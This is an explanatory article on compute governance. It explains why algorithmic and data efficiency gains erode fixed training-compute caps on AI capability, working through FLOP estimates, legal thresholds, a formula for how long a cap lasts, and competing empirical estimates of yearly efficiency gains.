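# How algorithmic efficiency gains weaken fixed training-compute caps on AI capability

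## Training-compute caps and the argument that they lose their effect

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A training-compute cap forbids any training run above a stated number of operations. Several proposed international agreements contain such a cap, while the thresholds in existing laws are milder and trigger duties such as safety testing. Both kinds of rule rely on the observation that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so limiting computation also limits capability. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. Many writers on AI governance therefore think the cap must be lowered over time to stay effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the loss of effect from efficiency gains as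 the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

### Counting training compute

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The amount of arithmetic this takes is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

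One can therefore count training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. One can also count it from the model, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

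Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the reported figure that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists. About 200,000 A100s would take a week to do this much computation at full speed, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak. The paper also lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and outside estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

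There is no agreed standard for which compute counts toward the total. Developers first pre-train a model on a large amount of general data, then shape it for use in later stages called post-training. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and partly because developers fine-tune the same base model many times. Their case looks weaker for current models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

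### Why compute stands in for capability

A regulator worried about dangerous models would prefer to measure danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares estimates of risk, tests of capability and training compute. Risk estimates measure danger directly but are still highly unreliable. Capability tests are more workable, and they track risk better than compute does. Compute is the crudest of the three measures, but a developer can state it early.

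Large training runs cost millions of dollars and need thousands of chips, so companies plan them closely and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. A cloud provider can also check the total, because it sees how many chips a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score well or badly on a particular test, but with a given set of algorithms, using less compute produces a weaker model. A high threshold also leaves out small firms and universities, which can't afford such large runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

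In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens (2026) found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance among frontier models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. The second result matters at least as much for a cap, because a strict cap would confine everyone to smaller models, where know-how makes the most difference between developers.

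Training compute is connected to harm only through several loose correlations. Heim and Koessler reason that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Loss is the error a model makes in predicting text, and it is what researchers usually mean by performance in this context.

The relationship between training compute and loss is smooth enough that researchers describe it with equations called scaling laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out that these equations assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality. When either improves, the same compute produces a lower loss. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that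 most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

Loss in turn predicts capability unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may be right, but the jumps still matter to a regulator because many tasks require a fully correct answer. Post-training makes loss a still weaker predictor of capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not capture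 the effects of reinforcement learning at all.

Besides the model itself, risk depends on who wants to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Some dangerous tools also need very little compute. No plausible compute cap on general-purpose models would have covered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for them.

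### Caps and reporting thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute, though a crude measure, can still be a good first filter. When a model crosses a reporting threshold, the developer notifies an authority and tests the model, and what happens next depends on the results. The EU AI Act also lets a provider show that a model above its threshold poses no systemic risk.

A cap has no such second stage, because it forbids the run before anyone can test the model. Errors in the measure therefore do more harm, whether they block a harmless model above the limit or allow a dangerous one below it. Heim and Koessler conclude more generally that cruder measures should come with lighter and less final requirements, which counts against caps unless there is a strong reason to act before training.

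The main values in law and in MIRI's 2025 draft agreement are these:

| Instrument | Training compute | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk; the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate risks |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since rescinded) | 10^26 operations | The developer had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests |
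| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a "frontier model", to which the law's duties attach |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors monitor the training run |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | Training is forbidden |

Only the last row is a cap. Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times that much compute and DeepSeek-V3 about three times, while none of the four models listed earlier reaches 10^26. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Other proposals for international agreements set the ban at different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that give a number set the prohibited level between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The people proposing these limits broadly agree on the aim, so the thousandfold spread suggests that little is known about where danger begins.

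### Why cap compute before anyone knows what a model can do

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, which gives those who favour a cap a strong reason to act before training. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but it settles for limiting compute because it may be too late to contain a model by the time testers find a dangerous capability.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why containment would be hard. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but the finished model can run on a few. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy. Even a government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival that no copy survived. It is far easier for inspectors to watch large training sites than every small cluster that could run the finished model.

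Testing after training also gives limited assurance. Evaluators can miss capabilities, and some appear only once users find better prompts or developers fine-tune the model further.

This suggests setting the cap at the highest level of capability at which developers and outside testers have good reason to trust their methods for checking and monitoring models. The cap can rise as those methods improve. The idea has support inside the industry, though with loss as the measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. As summarised by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, the proposal is that laboratories adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

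Expressing "what safety methods can vouch for" in FLOP is hard because, according to MIRI, nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. MIRI therefore proposes a cap well below the training compute of the frontier models of the time, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It acknowledges that a cap set too low would give up a great deal of useful AI. The case for having some cap is thus much stronger than the case for any particular number.

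### The argument in steps

Suppose a group of governments has chosen its number. The argument that the number cannot stay where it is runs as follows.

1. The governments set the cap to keep everyone from training a model above a chosen level of capability.
2. The training compute needed to reach that level falls as algorithms and data improve.
3. The improvements work for models trained with no more compute than the cap allows.
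4. The improvements continue while the cap is in force.
5. So, after some time, a developer can reach the chosen level without exceeding the cap. The cap is then no longer binding: it still limits compute, but it has stopped holding capability below that level.
6. So governments that still want to hold that level must lower the cap.

The argument applies only to caps meant to hold AI to a certain level of capability. A government that capped compute to delay progress by a few years would have achieved its goal even if capability later gradually passed the old frontier.

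Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, distinguish this from evasion. A developer cannot simply choose to use less compute on a given day and keep the same capability, but a year later it will have better methods to choose from. The rate of decline is much less certain, and Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

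Developers working under a cap may not get the benefit, since an improvement that pays off only in very large training runs is useless to someone who may not conduct one. The pace of improvement might also slow. MIRI's draft would restrict research into methods that dramatically reduce the compute needed for training, so that its cap stays effective for longer. Barnett expects such restrictions to be hard to verify, and far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

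The usual argument also has a logical gap. The compute needed for a capability can keep falling and still level off above the cap. The conclusion follows only if the total fall is larger than the distance between the compute the capability needs at the outset and the cap. MIRI deliberately sets its cap low to create such a distance, and calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

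Capability can also grow under a training-compute cap if a developer lets a finished model compute for longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty on developers who do this. Longer computation could make a cap ineffective even if training methods did not improve, so it is a further concern, separate from the argument about training efficiency.

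The final step, from "no longer binding" to "must be lowered", assumes that policymakers still want to limit capability to the original level. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise a threshold instead: models above it may prove harmless, or society may get better at withstanding attacks. Either would be a reason to set a cap that allows more capability, but efficiency gains would then weaken the new cap in the same way. Lowering a cap also works only while inspectors can find the training runs it forbids. Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer GPU, which would probably make governing AI through compute infeasible.

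## Measuring efficiency, and the arithmetic of a fixed cap

How long a fixed cap can block a forbidden capability depends on how far the cap is below the compute that capability needs, and on how fast better training methods reduce that need. Calculating that time requires measuring improvements in training methods in FLOP, the same unit as the cap.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

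Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a year later someone trains an equally good one with 5 × 10^23. The newer method needs half the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain more generally as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the model's design and how developers divide the compute between parameters and data.

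The efficiency gain is written as a function, f(C), because it can depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Most published estimates assume that f(C) is the same at every size, in which case a single number is enough.

The gain also depends on what counts as equal performance. Mertens found that improvements shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024 cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems. A government worried about one particular capability, such as help with designing pathogens, should therefore be wary of a figure based on general exam questions. No figure exists if the old method's performance levels off below the new one's,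 because no amount of compute would let it catch up.

Multiplying the gains from separate innovations does not give the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, swapped its improved components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much extra compute each change required. They then multiplied the results, along with the gain from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The product predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the previous design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. They attribute the difference to the modern components suiting one another, so that an old part does more harm in a new model than in an old one.

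Effective compute is a run's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end of that year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP relative to the start. A fixed cap on training compute therefore permits more effective compute as methods improve.

The measured efficiency gain can depend heavily on the reference method. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, the efficiency of the same series of ever larger models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. For a cap, the natural reference is the best method available when the cap takes effect.

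### Reading a cap off a graph

Picture a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. With a given method, more compute buys more capability, so the method appears as a line that rises to the right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They describe the line as

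capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope, which measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the height of the line, which rises as methods improve. When b rises and k stays the same, the whole line moves up. Because the line is straight, this is the same as moving it to the left, so any given capability now needs less compute by a factor of e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b.

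Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. By the same estimate, a developer who never increases its compute gains about 0.3 units of capability a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at that rate better methods alone would close the gap in three and a half years. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for the yearly gain, so closing the gap could take from two to ten years.

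On this graph, a cap is a vertical line, and training runs to its right are forbidden. The best model anyone may train with a given method is at the point where that method's line crosses the cap. The cap works as long as that point stays below the capability governments want to prevent.

An innovation can also make the line steeper instead of moving it sideways, so that large runs gain more than small ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with two lines that spread apart to the right. The line might then cross a low cap at almost the same point as before. Ho and colleagues had too few models to test whether the slope changed, and assumed it did not.

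### Catch-up and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability reachable with a given amount of compute. If everyone had the same methods, and the line relating capability to compute shifted without changing slope, one could calculate either from the other.

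Catch-up can be very fast. Mertens found that the least compute any major developer needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, and close to 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, which could by itself explain all of their improvement. These results are weak evidence about what the leaders could have done on a fixed compute budget, because none of them kept to one.

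Developers who are catching up have help that the first developer to reach a capability lacked. They can train smaller models on the outputs of an existing strong model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the larger model's training compute. Later developers also know that the capability can be reached, and often have some idea how to reach it.

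The rate that matters for a cap depends on whether the forbidden capability already exists. If governments want to stop others from reproducing what today's best models can do, the relevant rate is catch-up progress. If they want to prevent a capability no model has yet, such as the superintelligence that MIRI's draft agreement is about, the relevant rate is frontier progress at the compute the cap allows, because there is no model with that capability to distil.

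A cap set below the current frontier, as in that draft, would probably involve both in turn. The regime Barnett describes, which is based on the draft, would let people keep running existing models. Unless the agreement also banned distillation, developers could use those models to bring models trained under the cap up to today's frontier fairly quickly. After that, they would have no better model to distill from, and progress would probably slow.

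Catch-up is easier to measure, since it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of compute. To measure frontier progress at fixed compute, researchers must either extrapolate from a fitted line or find models of different ages that used nearly equal compute. Ho and colleagues checked their main estimate with the second approach, comparing models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference amount. The yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4.

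### Cheaper chips and better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training when nobody limits compute. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money. So the biggest spender reaches a new capability first, followed by mid-sized firms and then individuals, and by then the biggest spender has moved on to more advanced capabilities.

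To see what a cap does to this picture, it helps to split the cost of training into two steps, as Pilz and colleagues do:

compute = f_h(money)
performance = f_a(compute)

Cheaper chips improve the first function, and better training methods improve the second. A cap limits compute to some value C0, so the best permitted performance is f_a(C0), which doesn't depend on the price of chips or the developer's wealth. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run at the cap, but the run produces the same model.

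*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 10^25 FLOP training run, whose 2024 cost Heim and Koessler estimated at $7 million, would cost less than $2 million by 2029, but with 2024 methods it would not produce a better model. Some software improvements also lower the cost of a run without changing what a cap permits. Flash Attention, for example, performs part of a Transformer's calculations faster and with less energy, but uses the same number of operations.

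A limit on spending would weaken much faster than a limit on FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to train a network to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Over the same years, Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have cut the cost of each operation 11-fold. The two gains multiply, so a limit in dollars would have loosened about 480-fold, compared with 44-fold for a limit in FLOP.

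Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead of everyone else, and perhaps to use their better models to defend against misuse of weaker ones. A cap would undermine this reassuring conclusion, because extra money could not buy a run larger than the cap allows. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford the largest run allowed, and any lead has to come from better methods or from models trained before the cap. Many developers may therefore become able to build a dangerous capability under the cap at nearly the same time. Secrecy would reduce this effect somewhat, since leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they used to.

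### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let C0 be the cap, and let R be the compute that the forbidden capability needs on the day the cap takes effect. The margin is R/C0. If better methods divide the required compute by g every year, the capability needs R/g^t after t years. The cap stops being binding at the time T when this has fallen to C0:

R/g^T = C0

g^T = R/C0 = margin

T = ln(margin) / ln(g)

With a margin of 100 and g = 3, this gives 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years.

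Estimates of g vary widely. A value of 1.57 is slightly below the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. The most commonly used figure for language models is 3, which falls within the range of 2 to 6 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. Epoch AI's best guess, counting post-training, is about 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an overall expectation of about 20 for the following year.

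| Yearly efficiency factor g | Lifetime with a margin of 10 | Lifetime with a margin of 100 | Fall in required compute over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 9-fold |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 100-fold |
| 20 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 400-fold |

The time a fixed cap lasts grows only with the logarithm of its strictness. Making the cap ten times lower adds 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10, however low it already is. To last ten years, a cap would have to start about 59,000 times below the compute the capability initially needs if g = 3, and ten billion times below if g = 10.

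GPT-5's estimated training compute is 66 times MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP (R = 66). If the cap had taken effect when GPT-5 was released, developers could have matched that model within the cap after 3.8 years if efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), or after 1.8 years if it rose tenfold each year (g = 10). MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, however, so how long its cap would last depends on the R of a superintelligence, which is unknown.

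Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. By this arithmetic, that is true only if the margin is small or g is very high. A margin of 10 lasts just under seven months at g = 60, the top of the range Barnett cites, and two years at g = 3, the bottom.

### Lowering the cap, and drift between reviews

To hold the permitted capability constant, governments have to hold the effective compute at the cap constant. If C(t) is the cap after t years, its effective compute is C(t) × g^t, and setting this equal to C0 gives the schedule

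C(t) = C0/g^t

At g = 3, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five. At g = 10, it has to fall to 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single A100 chip at full speed can perform in about nine hours.

This schedule preserves the original margin. Governments that only care about staying below the forbidden level could instead keep the cap fixed for T years and then lower it at the same rate. People would get more use out of AI in the meantime, but the governments would need to know R to decide when to start lowering it.

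Legislators seldom adjust a cap continuously. If they reset it every two years, the compute needed for a given capability falls 9-fold between reviews at g = 3 and 100-fold at g = 10. Just before a review, a developer could therefore train within the cap a model that would have needed 9 or 100 times the cap just after the previous review. A margin of 10 would barely last the first two years at g = 3 and would run out after one year at g = 10.

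Governments would have to review the cap every seven or eight months at g = 3, and every three or four months at g = 10, to keep the drift below a factor of two. Alternatively, they could set each new cap low enough that it would still be strict enough at the next review. With two-year reviews and g = 3, the cap would then be nine times stricter than necessary on its first day.

An automatic schedule would avoid the delay, but someone has to choose g in advance. If governments lower the cap 3-fold a year and efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the permitted effective compute still grows about 11-fold in two years. If efficiency improves only 1.57-fold a year, the same schedule unintentionally cuts permitted effective compute by nearly half each year.

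### When the formula holds

These calculations assume that governments know the danger level R. If the capability needs ten times less compute than they think, the cap fails 2.1 years early at g = 3. Existing proposals span a thousandfold range, which is equivalent to 6.3 years at the same rate. Governments would also have to work out R for the most efficient developer, whose methods may be secret. If the 61-fold gap that Mertens found between developers of smaller models applied here, a 100-fold margin calculated for an ordinary developer would be less than twofold for the most efficient one. Testing models just below the danger level may not establish R either, because capabilities can jump, as GPT-3's arithmetic did.

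The formula also holds only if g stays constant. If g varies, the cap fails when the product of the yearly factors reaches the margin. Suppose g is 3 for two years and then rises to 10 because AI systems have taken over much of the research. A margin of 100 then lasts about three years instead of 4.2. Progress may also be uneven, as Gundlach and colleagues think it has come mostly in rare large steps, with small refinements in between. A cap could then hold for years longer than the table shows, or fail within months of a single discovery.

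The last condition is that the gain be the same for runs of every size. If it varies with size, the calculation needs the function f. Let f_t(C) be the gain of the methods available after t years over those available at the start. After t years, a run of R/f_t(R) FLOP matches an original run of R FLOP, so the cap stops binding when f_t(R) reaches R/C0. If new methods help mainly in very large runs, a yearly factor measured at the frontier overstates the gain near the cap, and the cap lasts longer than the table indicates.

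## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

How long a fixed cap remains effective depends on g, the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. For language models, published central estimates of g range from about 2.5 to about 60. They differ partly because researchers studied different periods and different stages of training. The rest of the spread comes mainly from limited data and the choice of statistical method. All the estimates are based on developers who could use as much compute as they could afford, so g may be different under a cap.

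### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure for image recognition by re-implementing popular open-source networks. Over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, that is about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports a faster rate, based on a statistical model fitted to data on a hundred image-recognition systems. It found progress equivalent to doubling everyone's compute every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval was 4 to 25 months per doubling, or 8-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

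The familiar figure of 3-fold a year for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a scaling law for loss:

loss = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from data. The two q terms represent the efficiency gain. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from its data as an older model would from twice as much. The researchers assumed that both q terms grow by a constant percentage each year, and looked for the percentages that best matched the losses of real models. They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall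 each year.

The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is based on this work. After updating the data, Epoch AI gives a much wider 95% interval, from 1.5 to 64, around the same central estimate. Quoting the older range therefore overstates how precisely the rate is known.

### A line through the cheapest models

Researchers who study recent models mostly use one of two methods. The simpler one requires each model's release date, training compute and score on some test. The researcher picks a score, marks the first model that reached it, and then marks each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. The researcher then plots the marked models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate of decline. If the line drops by 1.2 powers of ten in a year, for example,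 the required compute has fallen by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. The researcher repeats this for other scores and averages the slopes.

In a December 2025 MIRI analysis, Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a given score was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, which generally gave more weight to scores with more data, was 57-fold a year.

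The results vary widely from score to score. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year for a score of 20 and 210-fold a year for a score of 25. For a score of 45, the fitted rate was almost 30,000-fold a year, based on six models that appeared within seven months of one another. Extrapolating a steep drop over a few months to a full year can easily produce such a number. Leaving out only the score of 45 cuts the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer summary.

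Ho and colleagues tried the same method on their own capability scale. They divided the scale into overlapping bands and fitted a line in each band where at least three models had set a new low for compute. The ten resulting rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They also give an example of how the method can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

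Ho and colleagues consider these results less reliable than their main estimate from a fitted formula. MIRI prefers the simple method, partly because the formula depends on a slope estimated from only twelve models. Both criticisms seem fair. The simple method makes few assumptions, but a single model can change its result a lot, and the formula is more stable only if its assumptions hold.

### Two Qwen models

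As a sanity check, MIRI compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13), or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI added 10% for post-training to reach 8.6 × 10^24. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. MIRI puts its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much.

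In its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem at length before answering, the smaller model still outperforms the older one. An 11-fold fall in seven and a half months equals about 46-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, the same fall would have taken 26 months.

MIRI chose this pair partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, so the comparison does not establish a typical rate. The newer model also produced about 60 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and MIRI estimates that running the tests cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Higher running costs therefore offset part of the saving in training. Reasoning can't explain the whole gain, though, because the two base models also scored very close to each other before post-training.

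### Fitting a formula

The second method starts from an explicit relationship between compute and capability, such as the line with slope k and height b that Ho and colleagues used. They first estimated k from families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Within a family b stays the same, so differences in capability come from compute. They then calculated b for every other model by subtracting k × ln(training compute) from its capability, and measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k and raising e to the result gives their central estimate of 6-fold a year.

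Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The answer depends heavily on the choice of family:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in required compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |

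A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k greatly affects the estimate. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value and were suspicious of the result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

The estimate in the last row of the table probably errs in the other direction. The largest models tend to be recent and to use the newest methods, so fitting a line through all models attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods with an ordinary regression on compute and release date, which gave an estimate of 20-fold a year.

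Ho and colleagues also measured the rise in b among the models with the highest b, instead of among the most capable models. The result was 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure is arguably better for a government setting a cap, because the first developer to reach a forbidden capability within the cap would probably be among the most efficient.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year.

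Whitfill and colleagues then estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families that, when only compute changes, time horizon grows with roughly the 0.45th power of training compute. In round numbers, effective compute must grow about 13.7-fold for time horizon to grow 3.3-fold. If actual training compute grew fourfold a year, better methods supplied the remaining 3.4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation, which matches time horizons to estimates of each model's compute, gives 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

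This estimate has the advantage of including post-training, and a government can learn more about dangerous abilities from long software tasks than from exam questions. But the power of 0.45 comes from just two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues are cautious about applying it to others.

### Disputes over the data

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven MIRI's result. Both have a reputation for having been trained with enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. When a model trained this inefficiently is the first to reach some score, the next competent developer to reach it appears to have made a huge advance in efficiency.

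Scher had already tested how much single models mattered by removing each record-setting model in turn, working out which models would then hold the records, and refitting the line. At eight of the nine scores that counted towards the average, the slowest result was still nearly 8-fold a year or faster. At a score of 10, however, removing one model could lower the rate to 1.15-fold. In response to Shah, Scher also dropped both suspect models at once, which lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Shah conceded the point but noted that this was a large change in the average for two models.

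Errors in the compute estimates can still distort the results even when models are removed one by one. The method always selects the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is far too low sets a record, while one that is far too high usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis produced rates of around 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong database entries.

Many leading models are missing from the data because companies such as OpenAI rarely disclose their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3, plausibly with less compute. If it were included, the line at that level would start lower and fall less steeply. Shah still expects missing models to bias the estimates downwards overall, presumably because the companies with the best methods often keep their figures secret.

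Test scores can also improve faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure, because developers train with popular benchmarks in mind and test questions end up in training data. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with recent ones on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, which is about the gain from doubling training compute, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A constant bias of that size would not change the yearly rate, which would be too high only if developers had increasingly trained to the test.

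MIRI's choice of index creates a related difficulty, because the index gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for that in 2023. Older models therefore look weak on the index, and newer ones look very efficient by comparison. Scher argues that people now use AI for such tasks, so getting better at them is real progress. Still, the rate of efficiency gains in tool use may be a poor guide to the rate in, say, knowledge of chemistry.

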